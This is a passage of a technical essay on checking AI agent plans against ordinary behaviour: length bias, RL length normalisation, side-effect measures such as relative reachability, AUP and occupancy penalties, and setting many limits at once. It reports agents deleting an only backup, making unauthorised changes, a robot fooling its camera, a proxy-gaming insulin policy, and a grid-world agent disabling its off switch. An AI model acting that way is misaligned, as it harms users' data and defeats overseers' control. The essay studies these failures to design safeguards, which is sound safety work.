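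A designer who takes "ordinary length" from the base may also be picking up a side effect of its training. Many translation models learn with "label smoothing", which trains them to leave a little probability on every word, including wrong ones. According to *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding* (Liang, Wang and Cao, 2022), this acts as a hidden penalty on length and gives a fully trained model a maximum translation length that doesn't depend on the input. Rough arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose smoothing spreads 10% of the probability over 32,000 words. Stopping immediately then has a surprisal of at most about 18.3 bits, while every correct word has a surprisal of at least 0.15 bits. A translation longer than about 120 words is therefore less probable than an empty one, even if it is perfectly predictable. When Liang and colleagues undid the smoothing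 at translation time, the BLEU score rose by up to 0.3 points at a beam width of 4 and by up to 2.8 points at a width of 200.

### Loops, and outputs that never end

Total surprisal favors plans that stop early, but average surprisal favors longer plans if the added steps are more predictable than the earlier ones. Repetition is the easiest way to make steps predictable. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had the language model GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages, producing 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several methods. They found that the vast majority of phrases they tried, even ones sampled at random, became more probable with each repetition.

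With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, 73.66% of the passages ended in a loop (a phrase occurring at least three times in a row), compared with 0.28% of human text. The greedy passages had a perplexity of 1.50, or about 0.6 bits per token, and the human ones had a perplexity of 12.38, or about 3.6 bits per token. That gap is wide enough that a lower limit on average surprisal per token would catch most pure loops.

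A limit on total surprisal can miss loops altogether. If a phrase has a surprisal of 40 bits the first time and half as much with each repeat, the total never reaches 80 bits, however often the phrase repeats. Real models don't follow this pattern exactly, but a loop whose surprisal keeps falling can run for a very long time without using much of the limit. The average can also miss a loop if odd actions elsewhere in the plan offset it, just as file reads offset the thirty rentals.

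In the same experiments, GPT-2 stopped immediately after the prompt when the beam width was 64 or more. The model could therefore produce either endless repetition or no text, depending on the beam width.

Text sampled directly from the model had a perplexity of 22.73, or 4.5 bits per token, and Holtzman and colleagues judged it incoherent. Such text is, by definition, typical output when the model itself is the base. A band centred on the model's entropy would therefore be centred on text stranger than what people write.

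A loop can continue forever if the search never selects the stop symbol. In the base with a 1% chance of stopping at each step, continuing is always 99% likely, so greedy decoding never stops. A random plan from the same base is certain to stop eventually. The 8 in $10^{14}$ chance of passing 3,000 steps therefore applies only to random draws, since greedy decoding always passes 3,000 steps.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved a general version in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*. They constructed a model that always gives the stop symbol some minimum probability, so sampling from it ends with certainty, but ranks that symbol below every other token at every step. Any decoding method that discards at least the lowest-ranked token at each step never stops on this model. Greedy decoding, beam search and the common sampling methods that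 draw only from the most probable tokens all discard that token.

The theorem shows only that such a model exists, so the paper also tests models trained on Wikipedia text. It counts an output as unending if it reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sequence. With greedy decoding, a simple recurrent network failed to stop for 12.35% of prompts and an LSTM, a better recurrent network, for 1.53%. Outputs sampled from the full distribution always ended. The small version of GPT-2, with greedy decoding and the limit reduced to 500 tokens, failed to stop for 37.91% of prompts.

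Their most interesting repair changes the model so that the probability of stopping rises at every step. At token t, it is at least

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^t$$

for a small constant ε. Once this passes one half, stopping is the most probable option and greedy decoding has to take it, which happens after about 0.69/ε tokens. With the ε of 0.0025 that Welleck and colleagues used for GPT-2, that is 277 tokens, and every output did end within the 500 allowed. With an ε of 0.0001, it is about 6,900, which explains why a few outputs of the simple recurrent network still ran past 1,500.

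With a base of this kind, a typicality constraint can detect excessive length from the surprisal. If ε is 0.001, running past 3,000 steps adds at least 6,500 bits of surprisal, compared with 43.5 when the chance of stopping is a constant 1%. That is 2.2 bits per step, enough to notice even when surprisal is averaged over the steps. But the base is less accurate. The repair raised the perplexity of GPT-2 from 20.92 to 27.25, or about 0.4 bits per token, and a rising chance of stopping makes no sense for jobs that take thousands of steps.

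### Dividing by length when training language models

Developers also divide by length in the reinforcement learning they use to make language models better at reasoning. These methods don't test whether a plan is typical, but they are still useful evidence because training puts an average over length through thousands of rounds of optimisation, and researchers can see how the lengths change.

In a common training method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model writes a group of answers to each question and a program scores them. Training then makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable. The formula averages over the tokens within each answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this penalizes long wrong answers less per token. Each token gets a hundredth of the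 penalty in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but only a thousandth in one of 1,000 tokens. Rewards for right answers are divided the same way, so short right answers get the strongest encouragement per token.

Liu and colleagues argued that this bias caused some of the growth in answer length during such training, which many people had read as a sign that models were learning to reflect. They removed the division by length, along with a second adjustment that gave extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on school competition maths with both methods. Answers kept getting longer under GRPO after the rewards had nearly stopped improving, but not under Dr. GRPO, which also produced substantially shorter wrong answers on five benchmarks. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reached a similar diagnosis. It found that a method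 produced longer outputs when trained on both right and wrong answers than when trained on right answers only, which fits the idea that the length comes from diluted penalties.

Programmers can also introduce the division by accident. Liu and colleagues looked at five open-source implementations of PPO, an older method, and found that all five divided by answer length even though PPO's formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every chunk of text has the same length and the division is harmless. By November 2026, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, listed Dr. GRPO as the standard fix for runs in which answers get longer but accuracy doesn't improve. Another popular fix, averaging over all the tokens in a group at once, isn't neutral either, because it gives long answers more weight than short ones.

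A second method is closer to a limit on surprisal. Training usually reuses answers that a slightly older version of the model wrote, and it has to stop learning from an answer once the new version has moved too far from the old one on it. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, measure the movement for a whole answer y of |y| tokens by

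$$r(y) = \left(\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y)}{P_{\text{old}}(y)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

The logarithm of this ratio is the change in the answer's surprisal per token. The method, GSPO, limits the ratio to between 0.9997 and 1.0004. Zheng and colleagues say that without the division by length, changes to a few tokens could make the ratio fluctuate widely, and answers of different lengths would need different limits.

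Even after dividing surprisal by length, different lengths still need different limits. A ratio of 1.0004 per token lets the probability of a 1,000-token answer rise by a factor of 1.5, but lets that of a 10,000-token answer rise by a factor of 55. If the allowance grew with the square root of length instead, the factor for the longer answer would be about 3.5. The fixed band of 0.2 bits per step has the same fault, because its total allowance also grows in proportion to length.

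*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses that square-root allowance. The method tracks the running product of the token ratios up to each position t. If the tokens are independent, the variance of the product's logarithm grows in proportion to t. A fixed limit on that logarithm rarely affects early tokens and constantly affects late ones, so the method widens the limit in proportion to √t. In tests on competition maths with two sizes of the Qwen3 model, it had a higher average score than both GRPO and GSPO.

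They also object, as does *VESPO* (2026), that the length-normalised ratio is biased, because the right weight for correcting from the old version to the new one is the true ratio of the two probabilities, not its |y|-th root. This may matter less in practice than it sounds, since *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared GSPO with and without the weights in a preliminary experiment and found that the learning curves mostly overlapped. If that holds up, GSPO works because it filters out whole answers whose probability has changed too much. That would make it a better analogy for a typicality constraint, which also accepts or rejects whole plans. The constraint would also share a weakness that *HISPO* (2026) describes in the ratio, which treats a whole chain of reasoning as one unit, so that a large change in one part can be hidden by small changes elsewhere.

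GSPO also inherited GRPO's length bias, and it can push lengths the other way. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, trained the same vision-language model with both methods and kept everything else equal. Answers grew longer under GRPO and steadily shorter under GSPO. They attribute this to GSPO's limits, which discard many more tokens, and more of them from wrong answers than from right ones. By their account, the right answers then dominate the update, and among these the division by length favours short ones. When they added a set of harder maths problems to the training data, GSPO produced longer answers instead. Their fix is to multiply each answer's contribution by its length, which cancels the division. This raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths competition by up to 6.9% over GSPO.

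Dividing by length lengthened the answers in some experiments and shortened them in others, depending on which answers passed the filter and on what the questions required. I would not expect a designer to predict the direction in advance. The practice is still in use, and *Glasseek* (2026) uses GSPO's length-normalised ratio to train agents that search for information.

### Setting an explicit limit on length

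The direct remedy is to treat length as a separate feature and set limits on it. For the base with a 1% chance of stopping at each step, an upper limit of 690 steps rejects about one genuine plan in 1,000. It also rejects every 3,000-step plan, however predictable the steps are. The limit works whether the constraint uses total or average surprisal.

The limit should depend on the job. A single limit drawn from all jobs is far too loose for a job that normally takes ten steps and may be too strict for a big one. A fair test compares a plan with the base's own plans for the same job.

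Even then, a search can return mostly outputs near the limit. Stahlberg and Byrne set a minimum length of a quarter of the source sentence, which ruled out the empty translation, but the most probable remaining translations were still too short, with a peak at 30% to 50% of the source length. When they fixed the length to that of the human translation, the BLEU score rose to 37.9, higher than beam search achieved. A tight limit can therefore work very well, but this one required knowing the answer's length beforehand. Outputs can also cluster near an upper limit. If longer plans score better, a search under the 690-step limit will tend to return plans of 600 to 690 steps, which make up only about 0.15% of random draws from the base. Each of these plans would pass the length check, so only a record of lengths over many jobs would reveal the pattern.

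A soft limit that only penalizes length may barely constrain it. Liu, Yin and colleagues gave their text models a maximum of 32,768 tokens and a penalty that starts at 28,672 tokens and grows to 0.3 at the maximum. A correct answer earns 1 point and proper formatting another 0.5, so a correct, well-formatted answer of the maximum length earns 1.2, compared with 0.5 for a short, well-formatted wrong one. The penalty was reasonable for discouraging answers that run out of room, which was their aim, but it would be nearly useless as a safety measure.

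Cutting a plan off at the limit also differs from rejecting it before it starts. If an agent is moving a database and has to stop at step 690, it may leave half the records in each place. If the whole plan is written before the agent acts, a check can count the steps and safely reject a plan that exceeds the limit. An agent that decides each step as it goes needs a warning early enough to finish or undo its work.

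Finally, the number of steps depends on what counts as a step. An agent can write one script that does the work of a hundred separate commands, and a limit on steps gives it a reason to. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the model could take at most five turns and write at most 8,000 tokens, but it could run a Python program in each turn. Neither cap limits how long a program runs. A single step of perhaps a dozen tokens can start a month-long computing job, so time, computing power and money need limits of their own.

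## Choosing features for resource use and side effects

A plan needs limits on its effects on the world as well as on the time, computing power and money it uses. A designer has to choose features for all of these and find out the normal range of each feature.

### Text, execution and effects

Some features come from the plan's text, such as surprisal, the number of steps and the tools the plan calls. A checker can compute these before anything runs. Other features come from execution, such as elapsed time, money, computing power and the permissions the agent uses. A designer can estimate these in advance and measure them during the run. A third group describes the plan's effects on the world, such as how much changes, whether anyone can reverse the changes and how long they last.

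A plan's text can reveal very little about its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes test tasks with hidden side effects. One is a lint task (checking code for stylistic faults) that deletes source files, although "run the linter" is a very ordinary plan.

Even among measures of resource use, one can fall while another rises. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) mentions an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra turns recovering the missing information. A designer who cares about money should therefore limit spending directly instead of limiting tokens.

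A workable procedure for building the list is:

1. List everything the agent could use up and everything it has permission to change. If the task doesn't need a permission, remove it, which works better than limiting its use.
2. For each remaining item, choose a number for the amount. For effects, add a number for reversibility (such as the hours of work needed to undo the change) and one for duration.
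3. Decide how to measure each effect, if possible in two independent ways.
4. Collect these numbers from ordinary plans for the same task, and have people check those plans for harm.
5. Go through past accidents. If an accident would have looked normal on every feature, add one that would have exposed it.
6. Drop any feature that varies so widely among ordinary plans that no limit on it would be useful. Each feature that stays adds false alarms.

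Measuring an effect with two instruments helps because an AI can easily satisfy a single instrument by accident. A commenter on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, a wiki page about AI that carries out bounded tasks, describes a robot that was supposed to put a block in a slot. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where it appeared on camera to be in the slot. Adding data on the robot's joint positions apparently fixed the problem.

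### Predicting the effects of ordinary plans

The base distribution over plans is enough to give the distribution of any text feature. For an effect e of a task t, the designer also needs a model of the world:

$$P(e \mid t) = \sum_x P(x \mid t)\, W(e \mid x, t)$$

Here W is the probability that plan x causes e in the environment where the agent will carry it out. A language model can supply P(x | t), but W depends on facts such as which files are on the disk. The same command might delete 12 files on one server and 40,000 on another.

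The practical way to get this distribution is to draw many ordinary plans for the task, run each one in a disposable copy of the system (or predict its outcome), and record what changed. Estimating rare effects takes a large sample. With 100 runs, there is a 37% chance that even the largest value is below the true 99th percentile. With 1,000 runs, about ten values should be above it.

Running an agent 1,000 times is affordable for some tasks. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran a coding agent 2,700 times, at a typical cost per run of $0.12 on the lowest reasoning setting and $0.56 on the highest. At those prices, 1,000 runs cost a few hundred dollars.

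The plan under test has uncertain effects too. Suppose it has a 2% chance of deleting an archive of a million files, and otherwise deletes 500. The median number of deletions is 500, which looks ordinary, so the check should use a high percentile of the plan's predicted deletions instead. These predictions are also least reliable for strange plans, because most of the evidence behind them comes from ordinary plans.

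### Freeing space on one server

Suppose an agent has to free 50 gigabytes on a server that compiles software. The designer draws 1,000 ordinary plans for this job, runs them on copies of the server and its network, and gets the figures below. (The numbers are invented.)

| Feature | Median | 99th percentile | Proposed plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surprisal (bits) | 140 | 175 | 151 |
| Steps | 14 | 45 | 11 |
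| Cost | $0.40 | $1.20 | $0.35 |
| Files deleted | 900 | 25,000 | 410,000 |
| Machines touched | 1 | 2 | 37 |

In the proposed plan, the AI finds that old build files are filling the disk and deletes them with the company's configuration tool. The command contains the name of a group of 37 servers instead of the name of one server. Only one word differs, so surprisal barely changes, and the plan is shorter and uses fewer resources than usual. It fails the typicality constraint on the number of files deleted and the number of machines touched.

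These five features would still miss a smaller disaster. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) casually asked agents to tidy a directory of five files. Two were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and one was the only backup of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agent products they tried deleted the backup. A count of deleted files can't catch this because the directory held only five. The designer also needs a feature that counts deleted files with no other copy. Its median and 99th percentile should both be zero.

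They will be zero only if the base plans are sound. If the designer had built the base from those agents' own runs, destroying the backup would have been typical. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 language models made changes that the user hadn't authorised, such as replying to the wrong email, in 15.2% of 2,211 runs across 201 office tasks. Keeping only the runs that met the user's goal hardly helps, since the rate among them was 12.8%. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the right response was to ask a question. On the other tasks, the rate among successful runs was 4.1%, still well above the 1% that a limit at the 99th percentile would exclude. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls this "harmful success" and points out that the apparent success may keep users from noticing the damage.

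A base of reference runs from one system may not suit another, even if both use the same model. In about 7,500 runs, Qu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped its task in 1.1% of runs under one agent framework, which asks the user before continuing, and 27.7% under another. Newer models may well do better, but a designer would still have to check the reference runs for unauthorised changes before treating those runs as ordinary.

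### Must the check reject a very cheap plan?

A typicality constraint usually shouldn't set a lower limit on cost. If ordinary plans cost at least $0.10 and a new one does the job for $0.02, the new plan may be better. A lower limit at the 1st percentile would also raise the false alarm rate for cost from 1% to 2%.

A very low cost can mean that the agent skipped part of the work. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 coding problems, four times each. The cheapest of the four runs succeeded a little less often than the second cheapest, and the more expensive runs did hardly any better than the second. A low cost is therefore weak evidence that something is wrong with a plan, and justifies a second look at most. Arbital suggests flagging unusual steps for the user to check, which suits this case better than rejecting the plan.

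Lower limits make more sense for things that careful work normally produces. For example, a software release with no tests is suspicious, and so is a clean-up that leaves nothing in the log.

Fewer side effects are generally better, but minimising them is risky in the same way as minimising surprisal. *Mild optimization*, a LessWrong wiki page, recommends getting the impact fairly low and then stopping, which puts less optimisation pressure on any flaw in the impact measure. A lower limit would stop an agent from minimising side effects, but it could also require needless ones. For example, an agent that could free 50 gigabytes by deleting one obsolete disk image might have to delete a few hundred more files to look normal. An upper limit, with no reward for being further below it, avoids both problems.

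### How much ordinary runs vary

For a known task, cost is fairly predictable. Smékal ran each combination of task, prompt and reasoning setting 15 times and found that costs typically had a geometric standard deviation of 1.34, so about two thirds of the runs cost between 1/1.34 and 1.34 times the typical amount. If the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve, the 99th percentile is about twice the median. The most expensive of four runs should cost around 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, and the most expensive of ten around 2.5 times.

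Other studies found almost the same ratios with different models. Bai and colleagues report a ratio of about 2 for their sets of four. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) report a typical ratio of about 2.5 in input tokens for sets of ten. (They work for a company that sells code-checking software, but that has no obvious bearing on this figure.) A limit of two or three times the median therefore looks realistic for resource use, provided the median is for the right task.

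The median cost of other tasks is nearly useless for predicting the cost of a new one. When Smékal predicted a new task's cost from four others, the typical error was 161%. A single trial run of the new task, costing 11 cents, cut the error to 36%, and ten trials cut it to 25%. Human judgement of difficulty is a poor substitute for a trial. Bai and colleagues found that 6.7% of the problems experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem expected to take over an hour.

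The reference runs should also use the same reasoning setting and a similar prompt. In Smékal's experiments, cutting a full specification to a short description raised costs by 29.7% on average and by 115% on one task.

A designer can match the reference plans too closely to the proposed one. The disk plan deletes about 11,000 files per machine, well under the limit of 25,000. If the check compared it only with other plans that touch 37 machines, the deletions might look normal. The comparison should depend only on facts that are fixed before the agent chooses a plan, such as the request and the state of the disk.

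Extreme runs are harder to deal with. In one of Trivedi and Schmitt's tasks, ten runs used between 1.4 million and 10.6 million input tokens. If token use were log-normal with a geometric standard deviation of 1.34, fewer than one set of ten runs in 20,000 would have such a large ratio between its largest and smallest runs, and the study had only 66 sets. Runs of a second version of the task, with messier code, used between 1.8 million and 14.3 million. The task itself probably has an unusually wide spread, so a limit needs to be based on the task's own spread as well as its median. Bai and colleagues found runs of the same task that differed by a factor of 30.

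Some effects may have even heavier tails. Suppose the chance of deleting more than x files falls in proportion to 1/x. Half of the runs that exceed any limit will exceed twice that limit, and a tenth will exceed ten times it. With the bell curve for costs, only about 1 in 7,500 of the runs above the 99th percentile would exceed twice that value. A limit at the 99th percentile has a false alarm rate of 1% in both cases, because the rate depends only on rank. But with the heavy tail, the largest deletion so far is a poor guide to the size of the next, and a deletion at the 99th percentile may already be a disaster. For such a feature, it is better to base the limit on how much damage the owner could repair.

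A feature that has always been zero has a similar problem. If none of 1,000 ordinary runs destroyed the only copy of something, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence range.

High cost is also a poor sign of danger. In the study by Bai and colleagues, agents in the most expensive runs kept viewing and editing the same files. A cost limit would mostly stop agents that were stuck, which is useful but doesn't replace limits on effects.

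### Effects that ordinary solutions share

Nobody can list every possible side effect in advance. To get around this, Yudkowsky's entry on low impact suggests that the AI should look for a solution with few effects beyond those that almost any non-extreme solution would have. For example, any sensible method of filling a cauldron leaves it full, but most methods don't flood the workshop.

The checker can turn this into a calculation by sampling many ordinary plans that succeed and letting c(e) be the share of them that cause effect e. It can then count the proposed plan's effects with c(e) below, say, 5%. Ordinary plans have some rare effects too, since each deletes its own particular files, so the checker should compare this count with the counts for ordinary plans. It should also count the common effects that the proposed plan lacks.

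Counting missing effects addresses a problem with defining "low impact" as staying close to what would happen if the AI did nothing. Another wiki page, *low impact*, describes a worldwide version of the cancer-patient case, in which the AI offsets its cure by keeping the global death rate where it was. The unchanged death rate looks good if the baseline is doing nothing, but it is bizarre compared with the results of ordinary cures.

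The calculation requires somebody to decide what counts as one effect. If the flood is a single effect, it adds one to the count, but if every wet floorboard is an effect, it adds hundreds. At a fine enough scale, nearly every effect is unique to one plan, and the test can't distinguish ordinary plans from unusual ones. The test also needs ordinary successful plans for comparison, and there are none for a cure that nobody has found. Yudkowsky thought the idea was far easier to name than to formalize.

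A commenter on the Arbital page preferred to have people reject plans with huge side effects and let the AI learn from their decisions. Designers then wouldn't have to define impact, but people can judge only the effects they notice. The clean-up agents' users, for example, might not have noticed that the backup was gone until they needed it.

### Relative reachability

Another approach is to measure what the agent makes impossible. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state y from state x as

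$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y under a policy π (a rule for choosing actions), and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty for being in state s instead of a baseline state s′ is the average loss of reachability over all states:

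$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S} \max\big(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\, 0\big)$$

Deleting a file does little harm if the agent can restore it from a backup, but if it was the only copy, the agent can no longer reach any future that contains the file.

The choice of baseline affects what the agent does. Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines in small grid worlds, scoring the desired behaviour 1 and the unsafe behaviour 0. In one world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer eating it, and scored 0. Using the state that would have followed if the agent had never acted fixed this, but failed when a vase was about to fall off a belt. The agent earned its reward for rescuing the vase, then put it back to break, because it would have broken if the agent had never acted. The best baseline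 in these tests was the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

That baseline has its own flaw, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with a car on a winding road. Doing nothing would cause a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. The disk-space agent would likewise escape a penalty for side effects if the server would crash unless something freed some space. Comparing its plan with ordinary clean-ups avoids this problem.

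They also tested whether an agent would disable its own off switch. With the never-acted baseline, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty covered only losses of reachability, but not when it also covered gains. Disabling the switch lets the agent do more, and a penalty only on losses doesn't count that increase. This is good evidence for two-sided limits on any feature that measures how much an agent can do.

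Krakovna and colleagues designed the measure to distinguish breaking one vase from breaking a hundred, which a simpler measure (whether the agent can still get back to the baseline) fails to do. The improvement is smaller than it sounds. Suppose a room has n intact vases, and the agent can break any of them but mend none. All 2^n combinations of broken and intact vases are reachable at first, and breaking k vases leaves 2^(n−k) of them. With no discounting, the penalty is therefore

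$$1 - 2^{-k}$$

or 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and almost 1 for a hundred. The hundredth vase costs practically nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could help, but choosing the weights is another way of choosing features. The exact calculation is also impractical outside grid worlds, because it needs the reachability of every state from every other.

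### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary goals. It penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could pursue those goals, compared with doing nothing. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give the agent the reward

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

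where R is the reward for the real task, Q_i is the most the agent could earn from auxiliary goal i after taking that action, ∅ is doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With one auxiliary goal for each vase, breaking k of n vases costs k/n, so the hundredth vase costs as much as the first. But then somebody has listed the vases.

Surprisingly, a single goal with no designed meaning could work. Turner and colleagues used SafeLife, a game that *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced as a benchmark for research on side effects. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earned points for creating or removing cells of certain colours, but none for leaving the green patterns alone. The side-effect score measured how far the green patterns ended up from where they would have been without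 the agent.

To make the auxiliary goal, the agent first moved at random and recorded 100,000 screens. A neural network learned to compress each screen into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to pursue this reward, then 3.9 million learning the real task with the penalty. The table compares the results with those of penalty-free PPO, a standard training method.

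| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Create cells | 28% | higher |
| Create cells among more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove cells | about 75% | about the same |

The results are encouraging but mixed. Turner and colleagues tested each agent in the environments it had trained in, usually a set of eight. AUP's side effects tended to increase with the number of environments but stayed below PPO's. Simply penalizing every changed cell prevented more side effects than AUP in two of the tasks, with some loss of reward. When new cells kept appearing, this simpler penalty failed and the agent usually earned no reward.

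Four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than one, even though adding goals should have covered more kinds of damage. Turner and colleagues could not fully explain this. They suspect that destroying patterns makes an agent less able to achieve a wide range of goals, which would explain why one goal was enough. When they raised λ well above its usual value, the agent stopped moving.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still builds on AUP, using auxiliary goals that the designer supplies. For a designer with a feature list, AUP is probably most useful as another feature, which compares a plan's AUP penalty with the penalties of ordinary plans for the same job. Any clean-up has to free some disk space, and this comparison wouldn't count the ordinary amount as a fault.

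### Constraining the states an agent visits

Many small departures from normal behaviour can add up to a large effect. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give an example from a simulator of diabetes patients, where an agent chose insulin doses. Its reward put too much weight on saving money, and the agent gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step. Each dose looked ordinary, but the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range.

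They therefore constrain where the agent ends up as well as what it does. The occupancy measure of a policy π is the discounted share of time it spends in each state s taking each action a:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}\{s_t = s,\ a_t = a\}\Big]$$

Training then maximizes

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}}) = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1$$

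where J is the expected reward and R̃ is the proxy, the imperfect reward that the designer managed to write down. The χ² term is severe on rare states. If the agent spends a thousandth of its time in a state that takes up a millionth of the base policy's time, that state adds 1 to χ². It adds only 0.01 bits to the KL divergence.

The penalty comes with a guarantee about the true reward, R, which the designer can't write down. Suppose R and R̃ have a correlation of r > 0 over the states and actions of the base policy, with standard deviations σ and σ̃. Then

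$$\frac{J(\pi,R) - J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R) - J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde R)}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is two standard deviations and χ² is 4, the true reward must rise by at least one standard deviation. If χ² is 25 instead, the bound is negative and does not guarantee any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost all penalties based only on action probabilities cannot give this kind of guarantee.

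In the glucose simulator, the base policy's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands). Training on the proxy with no penalty lowered it to −599. The χ² penalty on actions gave −74.8, slightly worse than the base, while the same penalty on occupancy gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. Occupancy penalties helped much less in a pandemic simulator, where the best one improved the true reward from −12.26 to −10.24, while training on the true reward reached −2.65. These figures are for the best penalty strength of each type, which a designer without access to the true reward would have to guess. The theoretically recommended strength is λ = σ̃√(1 − r²), but r is also unknown in practice. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) continues this line of work with the same definition of a correlated proxy.

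For a chatbot that gives a single reply, constraining actions is equivalent to constraining occupancy. The two differ for agents that take many steps, which are the ones that delete files and rent servers. Occupancy describes a policy over many runs, so it doesn't directly test a single plan. The nearest equivalent is the time a plan spends in states that ordinary plans rarely reach. Someone must still decide what a state includes. If a simulator records a patient's glucose but not their blood pressure, a policy that severely disrupts their blood pressure can still have an ordinary occupancy measure.

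## Testing many features at once

The disk-space constraint had upper limits on five features, each at the 99th percentile of ordinary plans. If the features are independent, 4.9% of ordinary plans exceed at least one limit, a rate most server owners could accept. A designer who lists everything an agent could use up or change will have far more than five features and has to set their limits together.

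### False alarms from 1,000 limits

If each of k independent features rejects a share a of ordinary plans, together they reject

$$1-(1-a)^k$$

For 1,000 features at 1% each, that is 99.996%. Only about one ordinary plan in 23,000 passes, so the agent can hardly do anything.

The usual remedy is to set an overall false alarm rate and divide it among the features. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. So if each of 1,000 features has a false alarm rate of 0.001%, together they reject at most 1% of ordinary plans, whether or not the features are independent. For a feature that follows a bell curve, with limits on both sides, lowering the rate from 1% to 0.001% moves the limits from 2.6 to 4.4 standard deviations from the mean.

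Raising the limit from 2.6 to 4.4 standard deviations lets many more dangerous plans through. Suppose dangerous plans average 4 standard deviations above ordinary plans on one feature, with the same spread. The share of them caught then falls from 92% to 34%. The problem is much worse for features with heavy tails. If the chance of deleting more than x files is proportional to 1/x, making false alarms 1,000 times rarer requires a limit 1,000 times higher, which would raise it from 25,000 deleted files to 25 million.

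The shares don't have to be equal. If ten features measure serious damage, the designer can give them half of the 1% and leave the other half to the remaining 990. The limits on those ten then tighten from 4.4 to 3.5 standard deviations, while the others loosen only to 4.6. Ranking features by importance therefore weakens most limits only slightly, and it helps most where a miss would do the most harm.

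A limit that only one ordinary plan in 100,000 exceeds is also hard to estimate from 1,000 reference plans. If the designer instead rejects any plan that scores higher than every reference plan on at least one feature, then with 1,000 independent features, about 63% of new ordinary plans will be rejected. The designer needs either far more reference plans or a curve fitted to each feature's tail, and the fit is least reliable far out in the tail, where the limit has to be.

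Related features, such as steps and cost, tend to raise false alarms on the same plans, so the overall false alarm rate is below the budget. The limits are then further out than necessary, and dangerous plans get through more often. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026), a paper on recognising unfamiliar images, gives a procedure that avoids this. The designer uses half of the reference data to convert each feature into a percentile rank, and scores each item by its highest rank on any feature. The designer then scores the other half to see how high ordinary scores go, and sets one limit on the score. A standard formula that assumes the features are independent was nearly right for the two statistics in the paper's method. For another pair, both measuring departures from a bell curve, the formula set the limit too far out and flagged far fewer familiar images than intended.

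With 1,000 plans in the second half, a limit set at 1% will usually have an actual false alarm rate between about 0.5% and 1.7%, however many features there are. But ranks can't distinguish a plan that barely breaks a record from one that breaks it a hundredfold. With hundreds of features, too many ordinary plans would tie for the top score, so the designer would have to measure distances instead of ranks.

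### Combinations that separate limits miss

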